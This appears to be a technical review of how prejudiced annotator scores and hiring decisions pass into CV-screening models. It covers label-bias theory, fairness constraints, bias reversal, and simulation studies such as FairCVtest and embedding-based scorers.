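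Five raters had scored each response from 1 to 7 using guidelines for hiring recommendations. The average of their scores had a reliability of 0.79, where 1 means the raters ranked the responses with perfect consistency. This implies a reliability of about 0.43 for a single rater under the Spearman–Brown formula, so averaging removed a lot of noise.

A prejudice that all the raters share looks like agreement, and it can even raise the reliability. Take the earlier model, in which every annotator deducts $d$ points for a foreign surname, and add a random error $e_{ij}$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the score that annotator $j$ gives applicant $i$:

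$$Y_{ij} = Y^*_i - dG_i + e_{ij}.$$

If a share $p$ of applicants have foreign surnames and quality is unrelated to surname, the reliability of the average of $m$ annotators' scores is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y^*) + d^2p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y^*) + d^2p(1-p) + \sigma^2/m}.$$

A penalty that all annotators apply adds the same variance to the top and bottom of the reliability ratio, so it raises reliability. For example, suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and five unprejudiced annotators reach a reliability of 0.79. If all five then deduct one point from the 30% of applicants with foreign surnames, reliability rises to 0.82, and the labels would appear to have improved in a check on agreement. To detect the penalty, a developer needs an outside measure of quality or an experiment that changes only the surname.

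### Predicting interview scores from appearance, accent and background

Leong and colleagues tried a less direct approach, measuring how well a model could predict the interview scores from traits that should not affect a hiring recommendation. Two other raters coded each interviewee's gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and any facial stigma, as well as how much of the room was visible and how bare the wall was. The researchers labelled each response as above or below the median interview score and trained models to predict this label from the nine traits alone.

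The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted "above average" responses that really were above average) with recall $R$ (the share of above-average responses that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.742, and a support vector machine scored 0.748. Always guessing "above average" scored 0.675. F1 understates the models' advantage over this constant guess, which scores well because it finds every above-average response. The random forest's precision and recall imply that it classified about 74% of responses correctly, compared with 51% for the constant guess.

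The nine traits also seemed to add information to a model that analysed the video and sound, which scored 0.727 alone and 0.765 with the traits. In one response that the researchers examined closely, a typical American accent raised the predicted chance of a favourable label by 17 percentage points.

These results probably overstate how much the traits reveal, because the researchers divided responses, not people, between training and test data. If seven of someone's answers were in the training data and the eighth was in the test data, a model could identify the person from their traits and repeat the label given to their other answers. The nine traits allow 81,000 combinations, and the cleaned dataset contained only 254 people, so many of them may have had a unique profile. About 40% of interviewees received the same label for all eight answers, which would make this shortcut effective.

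The differences between the models also suggest that the successful ones recognised individuals. Logistic regression, which gives each trait a fixed weight and cannot easily pick out individuals, scored only 0.572, barely above the 0.531 for random guessing in proportion to the labels. The methods that did well can all learn particular combinations of traits. If the raters had simply deducted points for certain accents or races, logistic regression should have performed better. A fairer test would use interviewees whose answers were all kept out of training. Leong and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings extend to new interviewees.

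Even a successful test on new people would not show that the traits caused the scores. Interviewees with a tidy background may also have prepared better answers, and a strong accent can make an answer harder to follow. The people who coded attractiveness watched the same interviews, so a confident performance may have influenced their codes. The two coders agreed poorly on accent (kappa 0.32), so its role is particularly hard to judge. To establish a cause, researchers would need to have different people deliver the same answers and vary the speaker's apparent origin at random.

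### From biased scores to a trained model

An equivalent experiment for written applications would put different surnames on identical cover letters, ask annotators to score them, train a model on the scores and test it on new letters. It would also need realistic differences in languages or phrasing between the groups, to show whether the model remains biased through these proxies after the names are deleted.

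A limited search of preprints found no study that did this. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), annotators compared pairs of CVs for clarity, fluency and overall quality without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, but the experiment varied the source of the text, not the applicant's surname. *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction* (2025) trains models on biased recruitment decisions, but the recruiters are simulated, so the researchers chose the bias.

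## Mathematical models of what biased labels do to a screening model

Without such an experiment, mathematical analysis gives the clearest account of how prejudice passes from labels into a screening model. Researchers specify the bias themselves, so they can work out exactly what a well-fitted model would learn from it. In one analysis, the model copies the annotators' prejudice, while in another it favours the group that a hiring manager was prejudiced against. The two analyses differ mainly in what the label records.

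### A model of biased labelling

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, start with correct labels and then corrupt those of one group. One of their motivating examples is a CV scorer that learns from a biased hiring manager's past scores. Applicants belong to a majority or a minority, and each label arises in three steps:

1. The best possible yes/no rule, $h^*$, reads the application $x$ and accepts or rejects it. It accepts the same share of each group. The applicants it accepts are called "qualified" below.
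2. A CV does not reveal everything, so the rule is sometimes wrong. With probability $\eta$, the applicant's true label $Y^*$ is the opposite of the rule's verdict. This noise is the same for both groups, and it is not the annotator's fault.
3. An annotator records the label $Y$. Majority applicants get their true label. If a minority applicant's true label is positive, the annotator changes it to negative with probability $\nu$. The annotator never changes a negative label to a positive one.

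A qualified minority applicant gets a positive label only if the true label is positive and the annotator leaves it alone:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid h^*(x) = 1,\ \text{minority}) = (1-\eta)(1-\nu).$$

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.3$, so annotators give a negative label to three in ten minority applicants who deserve a positive one.

| Applicant | Chance that the true label is positive | Chance that the recorded label is positive |
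|---|---|---|
| Qualified, majority | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qualified, minority | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Unqualified, majority | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unqualified, minority | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A model with enough data learns the probabilities in the last column. If it only accepts or rejects applicants, it accepts everyone whose chance of a positive label is above 0.5, so it still accepts the qualified minority applicants and the bias does no harm. But if it ranks applicants, it places every qualified majority applicant, at 0.90, ahead of every equally qualified minority applicant, at 0.63. As in the earlier callback example, a shortlist may then include nobody from the minority.

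The yes/no model fails suddenly as the bias grows. Once $(1-\eta)(1-\nu)$ falls below 0.5, most qualified minority applicants have negative labels, and the model makes the fewest errors by rejecting the whole group. With $\eta = 0.1$, this happens when $\nu$ exceeds about 0.44. When applications are less informative, less prejudice is enough to cause this, and the threshold for $\nu$ drops to 0.29 at $\eta = 0.3$ and 0.17 at $\eta = 0.4$.

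The field experiments give a rough idea of realistic values of $\nu$. In this model the minority gets $1-\nu$ times as many positive labels as an equally good majority, so $1-\nu$ is the selection-rate ratio in the labels. The callback gaps that Quillian and colleagues found correspond to a $\nu$ of 0.39 to 0.50 in France and Sweden, and 0.17 to 0.29 in Germany, Norway and the United States. The comparison is loose, because real employers ignore most good applicants from every group, while the model gives 90% of qualified majority applicants a positive label. When positive labels are as rare as real callbacks, a yes/no cut-off at 0.5 rejects nearly everyone, so the ranking matters instead.

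Real applicants also don't fall neatly into two types. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive a version for applicants with any chance of a true positive label. When mislabelling is the only fault in the data, it simplifies for minority applicants to

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = (1-\nu)\,P(Y^* = 1 \mid x).$$

The bias therefore in effect raises the threshold for minority applicants. A yes/no model accepts majority applicants who are more likely than not to be suitable, but with $\nu = 0.3$, a minority applicant needs about a 71% chance of being suitable, since $0.7 \times 0.71 \approx 0.5$. In this version, the bias first affects borderline minority applicants, then stronger ones as $\nu$ rises.

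### Flipped labels in real datasets

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) injected the same kind of bias into seven public datasets on subjects such as income, credit, crime and skin disease. None contains CVs. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, trained ordinary models without giving them group membership as an input, and tested them on unaltered labels. They measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a positive label whom the model classifies as positive.

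In US census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap between men and women was 8 percentage points before the researchers changed any labels. It rose to 21 points when they flipped 20% of the women's positive labels, and to 55 when they flipped all of them. In another US dataset, on who has a job, the gap between white people and others stayed at 5 points when they flipped 20% of labels and rose only to 9 when they flipped all of them.

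Proxies explain much of this difference. In the income data, a model could use the remaining features to tell men from women with an AUC of 0.93. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) In the employment data, the AUC for ethnicity was 0.68. When the researchers removed the features that best predicted the group, flipped labels did less damage. This agrees with the earlier formula for the penalty that remains after a name is deleted.

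Lost positive labels still do harm when the proxies for group membership are weak. In the employment data, the true positive rate of the white group fell as well. If a model cannot distinguish two groups, the lost labels lower its scores for both, which narrows the gap between them but leaves suitable people from each worse off.

### When a fairness constraint repairs the damage

A developer who suspects biased labels can make the model satisfy a fairness constraint during training. The constraint called equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's verdict, it requires

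$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1,\ \text{majority}) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1,\ \text{minority}).$$

Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint often doesn't inherit the bias in the recorded labels, even though the developer has only those labels to check it against. Their annotator removes positive labels from minority applicants at random, so those who keep one are a representative sample of those who deserved one. If half of each group is qualified and $\eta = 0.1$, the right rule accepts 90% of positively labelled applicants in both groups, whatever the value of $\nu$, and so satisfies the constraint.

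The constraint also blocks the worst mistake. A model that rejects the entire minority accepts none of its positively labelled members, so it would have to reject the entire majority too. That produces a great many errors unless the majority is small. Let $r$ be the minority's share of applicants. If mislabelling is the only fault in the data, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovering the right classifier reduces to

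$$r\nu < \frac{1-2\eta}{2(1-\eta)}.$$

The right-hand side, 0.44 at $\eta = 0.1$, is the limit that applied to $\nu$ alone without the constraint. A minority that makes up 20% of applicants can never reach this limit, even if annotators reject almost every suitable member. A disadvantaged group that makes up 60% of applicants would reach it at $\nu = 0.74$. Sharma and Deshpande show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so the constrained model always goes wrong beyond the limit.

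Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires the model to accept the same share of negatively labelled applicants in each group. In the example with $\nu = 0.3$, the right rule accepts 10% of the majority's negatively labelled applicants but 28% of the minority's, because many of those minority applicants are good ones whom the annotators marked down. Equalized odds therefore rules out the right rule.

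Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, which requires the model to accept equal shares of the two groups, but their counterexample depends on suitable minority applicants being missing from the data. If mislabelling is the only problem, the right rule accepts equal shares, and Sharma and Deshpande's condition for demographic parity reduces to the same inequality as their condition for equal opportunity.

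These guarantees depend on several assumptions that hiring data may violate:

- **Equal shares of qualified applicants.** If 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority were qualified, the right rule would accept 97% of positively labelled majority applicants and 90% of the minority's. Equal opportunity would then exclude it even if every label were correct. Two groups that apply for different jobs, or at different stages of their careers, could easily differ this much.
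- **Prejudice that strikes at random.** The annotator must be equally likely to mark down any suitable minority applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that better credentials did little for Black applicants may be due to chance, but if annotators do penalise the best minority applicants most, the right rule no longer passes the test.
- **Known groups.** The developer must know who belongs to the minority, and the model must be able to use or infer it, because the best rule may differ between groups. Employers often lack this information or may not use it.
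- **Unlimited data.** The proof ignores the errors that come from training on a limited number of applications.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, used simulated data to test two of these assumptions. They deleted some of the minority's positive examples, trained a seven-parameter model under a fairness constraint, and measured how often it agreed with the right classifier. Agreement was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples and no more than 20% of the minority's positives deleted, an unconstrained model did better. When 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority were qualified, agreement on minority cases fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

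The simulation set the noise $\eta$ at 0.4, so cleaner data would probably require fewer than 30,000 examples. Akpinar and colleagues also imposed equalized odds, so their finding that this constraint fails under label bias confirms Blum and Stangl's result and is not evidence against equal opportunity.

Even when the theorem holds, it covers only yes/no verdicts and does not rank the applicants the model accepts. An employer with ten interview slots and a hundred good candidates would need that ranking. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting the training examples can also recover the right classifier from biased labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) points out that such methods need strong assumptions about how the bias arose.

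### Collecting more labels

In Blum and Stangl's model, a larger dataset makes the problem worse, because the screening model gets better at predicting the annotators' labels, including their bias. With ten qualified applicants from each group, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.3$, the minority applicants will by luck have at least as many positive labels as the majority applicants about one time in nine. A model trained on such a small sample may therefore not learn the bias. With a hundred qualified applicants from each group, the minority applicants almost never have as many positive labels as the majority.

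Li and colleagues observed this in two experiments on active learning, in which software chooses the examples that people label next. They compared five ways of choosing, three of which were designed to reduce differences between groups. In each experiment they trained models on biased labels, then measured fairness once against the biased labels and once against a better standard.

The first experiment used the income data again. The recorded label was whether a person earned more than $50,000, which was true of about a third of men and a tenth of women. The researchers supposed that a developer wanted to predict something else, such as the income that people's skills deserved. They simulated this target by changing the labels of randomly chosen women to positive until the two rates matched. In Blum and Stangl's terms, the recorded labels had a $\nu$ of roughly two-thirds. The training set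 started with five men and five women and grew by one person at a time, up to 200.

The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the recorded labels, and the gap shrank as the labels accumulated. But it was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated target, and that gap grew. This happened even with a method that picks new examples partly to improve fairness, because that method measures fairness by the recorded labels. Part of the effect comes from the simulation, because the researchers chose the extra women at random and no model could have distinguished them from other women with low recorded incomes.

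The second experiment avoids that objection by using labels from real people. About ten paid annotators had marked each of 1,471 tweets as offensive or not. Li and colleagues compared these labels with those from an earlier project that had told its annotators to consider context. To imitate a bad case, they gave each tweet the label chosen by its annotator who was most biased against African American English. As they added labels, the gap in accuracy between dialects approached zero when measured against the biased labels, but widened when measured against the better labels from the earlier project.

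This is a worst case, and it concerns tweets, but it shows how biased labels could mislead a developer. The labels made the wrong group look disadvantaged, so a method that collects more data for whichever group is doing worse would have helped the wrong people. In both experiments, they also made one of the five selection methods look the fairest when it was the least fair.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether it helps to include the disadvantaged group in the training data at all. When they flipped 20% of the group's positive labels, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of the differences were small relative to the variation between training runs, so the result is weak evidence for excluding anyone. It does suggest that adding minority applicants to a dataset helps little if their labels are wrong.

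### When the label is job performance

So far, the label has been somebody's judgement of the application. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider a firm that instead trains a model on how well people performed in the job. Such data cover only the people the firm hired, a problem called selective labels. Most of the paper is about police searches, but they extend the argument to hiring.

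A manager sees the recorded features $x$ and something else, $u$, that never enters the data, such as the impression an applicant makes at interview. The manager estimates how well the applicant will perform and demands more from the minority ($G = 1$) than from the majority ($G = 0$). The manager hires if

$$E[Y^* \mid x, u, G] \geq c + \tau G,$$

where $c$ is the normal bar and $\tau$ is the extra requirement that the prejudice adds. The model then learns the average performance of the people hired, given $x$ and $G$. Rambachan and Roth prove that, for any given CV, this average rises or stays the same for minority applicants as $\tau$ increases, and does not change for the majority. They call this bias reversal.

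Suppose many applicants from a majority group and a minority group send the same CV. Interviews sort each group into three equal parts, whose chances of doing well in the job are 50%, 70% and 90%. The manager requires a chance of at least 60% from majority applicants, and so hires the top two parts, but requires at least 80% from minority applicants, and so hires only the top part. On average, 80% of the majority hires and 90% of the minority hires succeed. A model that uses only the CV and the group to predict the hires' success would therefore rate minority applicants with this CV higher, although the two groups of applicants are identical.

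The same data give the opposite result if the developer chooses a different target:

| What the model predicts | Training data | Majority applicant | Minority applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | People hired | 80% | 90% |
| The manager's decision | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Performance, counting everyone rejected as a failure | All applicants | 53% | 30% |
| True average performance | – | 70% | 70% |

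If the model predicts the manager's decision, it copies the prejudice, and Rambachan and Roth prove that this happens in general. The same is true if the developer fills in the missing performance data by counting rejected applicants as failures, because the prejudice then lowers the label itself. In the performance model, the prejudice only affects who is in the data.

The researchers illustrated both results with records of New York police stops that had led to a search. They invented search rules with varying degrees of bias against Black people and trained models on the searches that each rule would have produced. As the bias grew, a model that predicted whether police would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the half it rated riskier, while a model that predicted the search itself placed more there. The simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic data, but the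 researchers designed the search rules to match their theory.

### How far bias reversal applies to hiring

Most screening tools probably fall into the case where the model copies the bias in its labels. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring algorithms commonly use the human decision as the label. Scores from paid annotators also belong to this case, because the annotators judge every CV in the dataset and their judgement is the label.

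When a firm does train on performance, the reversal holds only if the performance measure is fair. This is doubtful, since supervisors' reviews are often biased, as *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) also points out. In the example above, 90% of the minority hires deserved a good review, 10 points more than the majority hires. If supervisors gave good reviews to only 75% of the minority hires, the model would again score minority applicants below the majority.

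The manager must also know something useful that the data omit. If managers relied on the CV alone, everyone with the same CV would have the same estimated chance, and a stricter bar could not pick out better people among them. Rambachan and Roth show that the result survives a certain amount of random error in managers' judgements. But a stricter bar selects for quality only as far as those judgements predict performance, and the very low agreement between recruiters in Cowgill and Perkowski's experiment suggests that this may not be very far. (Inconsistency may help in another way, since Cowgill has argued that a model can improve on human decisions if they are noisy enough.)

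The theory also assumes that prejudice raises the bar by a fixed amount. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are less reliable for one group, could lead to different results. Their theorem compares a more prejudiced manager with a less prejudiced one. It does not guarantee that the model favours the minority overall, because the groups may differ for other reasons.

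Deleting the applicant's name changes nothing in this model if the rest of the CV still reveals the applicant's group perfectly, so the minority keeps its advantage. If the rest of the CV reveals the group only partly, the manager's prejudice can widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on which CVs belong to the applicants the manager narrowly hired or rejected.

Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that, when labels are selective, enforcing equal opportunity can also create unfairness instead of remedying it. Suppose that capable applicants in both groups have scores spread evenly from 50 to 100. A firm hired every capable majority applicant but only those capable minority applicants with scores above 75. A developer applies equal opportunity by setting a threshold for each group so that the model accepts 80% of that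 group's capable people in the data. The thresholds are 60 for the majority and 80 for the minority. The model passes the fairness test on the firm's records, but among all applicants it accepts 80% of capable majority members and only 40% of capable minority members.

This is consistent with Blum and Stangl's theorem, which assumes that annotators mislabel suitable minority applicants at random, so those who keep a positive label still represent the group. A manager who holds minority applicants to a higher standard removes the weaker ones first, so those left in the data are better than the group as a whole. A developer therefore needs to know how the prejudice affected the data before choosing a constraint, and may not be able to tell from the data alone.

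### Which model is more profitable

A model that produces bias reversal is predicting applicants' success inaccurately, even though the reversal may sound like good news for minority applicants. In the example, it predicts a 90% success rate for minority applicants who would succeed 70% of the time. It also overestimates the majority's success rate, but by less. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, works out what such errors cost the firm.

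Jin considers only applicants from the disadvantaged group. A manager with prejudice level $\tau$ hires some of them, and a firm uses the records to build one of two models. One uses data on the people hired to predict whether an applicant is qualified, and the other predicts whether the manager would have hired the applicant. The firm treats the model's score as the probability that the applicant is qualified, and hires whenever the expected profit is positive.

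Under certain conditions, the two models are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. The firm earns more from the model that predicts qualification when prejudice is below that level, and more from the model that predicts the manager's decision when prejudice is above it. The main condition is that hiring everyone would lose money, since otherwise the firm would have little need to screen.

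Two extreme cases explain the result. In Jin's simulations, half the applicants are qualified, a qualified hire earns the firm 5 and an unqualified hire loses it 6. If the manager favoured the group enough to hire everyone, the performance data are complete and the model of qualification is as accurate as the CVs allow. The model of the manager's decisions accepts everyone, and the firm loses an average of 0.5 per applicant. If the manager was prejudiced enough to hire only a few outstanding people, the model of qualification predicts that everyone is outstanding, so the firm hires them all and loses an average of 0.5 per applicant. The model of the manager's decisions rejects everyone, and the firm breaks even.

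A model that copies the prejudice is therefore more profitable at that extreme only because it stops the firm from hiring anyone in the group, including the half who are qualified. An unprejudiced firm could still choose that model for profit, and would have the most reason to where past discrimination was worst.

The theorem does not locate the crossing point, which could lie where the manager is mildly prejudiced or even favours the group. It also relies on a technical assumption about the applicants for whom the two models give different results. Jin proves this assumption only for limiting cases, although the simulations produced a single crossing with all five probability distributions tried. Jin compares only two simple models, and a firm that corrected its performance data for the missing applicants might do better than with either.

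## Simulations that train models on deliberately biased CV scores

By the earlier equation for deleted names, a model that never sees a surname still passes on an annotator's penalty, in proportion to how well the rest of the application reveals the applicant's group. Nobody can work out that proportion by hand for a photograph or a page of text, so several research teams have trained scoring models on applications whose scores they had biased themselves. They also train the same model on the unbiased scores, so they can attribute any difference in the results to the labels.

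Most of this work uses FairCVtest, a public testbed from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. *Bias in Multimodal AI* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with photographs and structured data, and *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) added short biographies.

### How FairCVtest works

The researchers assembled 24,000 invented applicants from separate sources. In the 2023 version, each has a real photograph from a face database, a real biography from the web, a name and an occupation. Each also has seven "competencies", which are numbers between 0 and 1 for education, availability, experience, a recommendation letter and skill in three languages. Another number, $S$, records how well the applicant's sector suits the job. The unbiased score of applicant $j$ is

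$$T^j = \beta^j + \sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i x_i^j + \alpha_s S^j,$$

where $x_i^j$ is the applicant's level of competency $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight, which the researchers set after consulting a recruitment expert. The term $\beta^j$ is a little random noise, so two identical applicants can get slightly different scores. Gender and ethnicity do not enter the formula.

To imitate prejudiced scorers, the researchers then applied a penalty to women's scores. In a separate set of scores, they applied it to one of three ethnic groups and gave another group the reverse, a bonus. They trained a neural network on 19,200 profiles and had it rank the other 4,800, in which the groups were almost equal in size. The network never received gender, ethnicity or the name field as an input. There were three set-ups:

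- **Neutral:** unbiased scores, with ordinary photographs and biographies.
- **Biased:** biased scores, with the same photographs and biographies.
- **Agnostic:** biased scores, with most of the cues to gender and ethnicity removed from the photographs, and the cues to gender removed from the biographies.

The table shows who took the top 1,000 places.

| Set-up | Men | Women | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
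|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 51.9% | 48.1% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 30.8% |
| Biased | 72.9% | 27.1% | 50.8% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Agnostic | 52.8% | 47.2% | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% |

In the biased set-up, the selection-rate ratio was 0.37 both for women compared with men and for group 3 compared with group 1, less than half the four-fifths threshold. The researchers chose the size of the penalty, and a smaller one would have produced a smaller gap, so these ratios are not estimates for any real tool. But the neutral and biased networks differed only in their labels, so the labels caused the gap.

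### Biased labels need a cue in the inputs

The 2020 version separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the inputs. Peña and colleagues trained networks on the same biased scores but varied the applicant information used as input, then examined the top 100 of 4,800 applicants.

| Inputs | Men | Women | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competencies and the applicant's group | 87% | 13% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
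| Competencies and photograph | 77% | 23% | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| Competencies only | 50% | 50% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When the network was given only competencies, its inputs did not show which applicants the scorers had penalised, so its shortlist was balanced despite the biased labels. Adding a photograph brought back most of the gender gap. The face features came from another network trained only to recognise individuals, but features that distinguish one face from another also distinguish men from women.

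The balanced network appeared to be the worst in the experiment on the usual check, which compares predictions with the labels, because it could not reproduce the penalty. Petkova (2025) measured this effect in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, a bachelor's thesis that used the same profiles. Removing gender cues from the biographies more than doubled the average error against the biased scores, from 0.018 to 0.043, but hardly changed the error against the unbiased scores (0.050 before and 0.049 after). A developer who has only the biased scores would see a large loss of accuracy and might well put the cues back.

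### Recovering the applicant's group from inside the model

Peña and colleagues also tested how much the 2023 networks had picked up about gender and ethnicity. They took the internal features that each network computed after combining the photograph, biography and competencies, and trained three standard classifiers to guess the applicant's group from them. These are the best results:

| Set-up | Gender | Ethnicity |
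|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65.0% | 54.1% |
| Biased | 89.5% | 76.4% |
| Agnostic | 54.1% | 49.7% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The neutral and biased networks had the same inputs, but gender was much easier to recover from the biased one. Gender helps to predict a score that depends on it, so training on biased scores rewarded the network for extracting gender from the inputs.

A scorer can contain information about group membership without discriminating. The neutral network's features revealed gender 65% of the time, but its shortlist was still nearly balanced. An auditor who finds gender inside a model has a reason to check its rankings, and has to do so to find out whether the model discriminates.

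### Removing the cues

The agnostic set-up treats photographs and text differently. For the biographies, the researchers used versions without names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. For the photographs, they used a method called SensitiveNets, which retrains the face features against a detector. The detector estimates the probability $P$ that a face is male, and training adds the penalty

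$$\Delta = \log(1 + |0.9 - P|).$$

This value is smallest when the detector outputs 0.9 for every face, male or female, so training has to remove whatever the detector was using to tell men and women apart. The researchers did the same for ethnicity.

The repair nearly eliminated the gender gap but left a small ethnic gap. Group 3's selection rate was 83% of group 1's, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the groups' scores still differed more than in the neutral set-up. Peña and colleagues explain that they had removed gender from both the photographs and the biographies, but ethnicity only from the photographs. They think the competencies still acted as a weak proxy for ethnicity.

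This explanation is plausible but not certain. In the 2020 version, a network that saw only competencies divided its shortlist almost evenly between the ethnic groups, so the competencies revealed very little about ethnicity. SensitiveNets may also have left some traces of ethnicity in the face features. Part of the remaining gap does not come from the labels, since group 3 took 30.8% of the places even when the scores were unbiased.

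### Why FairCVtest cannot settle the question of surnames

FairCVtest conveys ethnicity mostly through faces. The researchers matched names and biographies to profiles by gender but not by ethnicity, so a profile with an Asian face can have any surname. A network could not have learned a penalty for foreign surnames from these data, even with the names as an input. Petkova ran into the same limit. Removing ethnic cues from the biographies did not significantly reduce the ethnic bias, because there were few to remove.

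For employers who do not ask for a photograph, FairCVtest therefore overstates one source of bias and leaves out others. In its data, the usual proxies for origin, such as languages and phrasing, are mostly unrelated to the applicant's ethnic group. A dataset built from real careers would keep more of these connections. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, modelled 1,730 synthetic CVs on 1,211 real ones donated by volunteers. About 15% of the donors felt foreign in the country where they lived. But the synthetic CVs contain only structured information on education, work and skills, without names, so they cannot be used to test for surname bias either.

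The penalty is also much more consistent than human prejudice. A formula applies it to every member of the group, whereas the recruiters in the experiments described earlier disagreed widely with one another. A network can therefore learn it from fewer examples than it would need for an erratic penalty.

### The same test with language models

Later studies drop the photographs and test whether text alone can transmit the bias. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to turn the biographies into embeddings, then trained a small network to predict scores from the embeddings and the competencies. Training on gender-biased scores instead of unbiased ones raised men's share of the top 500 places from 48.6% to 69.4% with BERT and from 47.8% to 67.0% with RoBERTa.

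The employer also lost good applicants. Of the women who belonged in the top 500 by their unbiased scores, the BERT-based model selected 79.6% when trained on unbiased scores but only 54.8% when trained on biased ones. Biased training led it to select more of the men who belonged there, but the overall share still fell from 78.2% to 71.2%.

Peña and colleagues tried two repairs. The first estimates how much each word contributes to the predicted scores and hides influential words that point to gender. In the women's biographies these included "husband" and "children". The second trains the network so that a second classifier cannot easily guess gender from its internal features. With BERT, men's share of the shortlist fell to 50.8% after the first repair and 54.2% after the second, but the second found more of the best applicants (83.0% against 75.4%). The first may have hidden some words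 that were informative about the applicant's work. But the model trained on unbiased scores also found fewer of the best applicants than the second repair did, so part of the difference probably has some cause other than gender bias.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared nine ways of encoding the biographies, from simple word vectors to OpenAI's commercial embeddings. They first measured how well a classifier could guess gender from an encoded biography and the competencies. It was right for 97% to 99.5% of applicants with the original text, and for 74.5% to 80.2% after scrubbing, which removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Much of the information about gender therefore lies in word choice, subject matter and style.

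They then trained scorers on the gender-biased scores, with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training is similar to the second repair above. The ranges below cover the nine encodings. The last two columns give the share of the true top 100 applicants whom the model also put in its top 100.

| Biographies | Training | Selection-rate ratio | Best women found | Best men found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
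| Original | Ordinary | 0.24–0.33 | 35–47% | 90–98% |
| Original | Adversarial | 0.35–0.70 | 49–69% | 86–96% |
| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 0.67–0.92 | 61–71% | 78–86% |
| Scrubbed | Adversarial | 0.64–0.89 | 63–75% | 84–92% |

Scrubbing the text narrowed the gap more than adversarial training did, and adding adversarial training to scrubbed text did not reliably narrow it further. Even on scrubbed text, seven of the nine encodings still produced ratios below 0.80 with ordinary training. These figures may understate the gap, because the researchers chose each model's settings partly to keep men's and women's scores similar. Small differences between encodings mean little, since a ratio of 0.72 corresponds to a split of 58 to 42 and a ratio of 0.92 to one of 52 to 48.

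Petkova combined scrubbing with round-trip translation, which translates a biography into French and back to flatten its style. Women's share of the top 100 rose from 23% to 44%. The thesis does not separate the effects of the two steps, so the translation may have contributed little.

### Real applications with added bias

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* comes closer to actual screening because it uses 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. The applications included CVs, essays and reference letters, and admissions officers had scored them from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged $b$ points, which created an average gap of $2b$. They then trained a model to predict the altered scores from text embeddings.

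To measure the model's bias, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version by swapping names, pronouns and other gendered terms. The average difference between the model's scores for the two versions was close to what their theory predicts:

$$\text{male score} - \text{female score} \approx -0.67 + 0.912 \times 2b.$$

The model reproduced about 91% of the added gap because the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. At $b = 1$, the labels favoured men by 2 points, and the model scored the male version about 1.15 points higher. At $b = 2.5$, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants.

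The −0.67 means that the model scored the female version higher even with no added bias. The researchers suggest that the embeddings missed something that the officers valued and that was more common among women, so the model used signs of gender in its place. When they added more detailed information about the applicants, the difference almost disappeared. An auditor who changes a name or pronoun can therefore see the score change even if the model didn't learn from prejudiced labels. The researchers offer this as another possible explanation for why Amazon's tool marked down the word "women's".

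A test that swaps only explicit gender terms can also miss bias. After the researchers replaced every such term with a neutral one, a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.812, down from 0.996. A scorer trained on the redacted text would pass the test, because redaction makes the male and female versions of an application identical and they get the same score. But it can still mark women down for the cues that remain.

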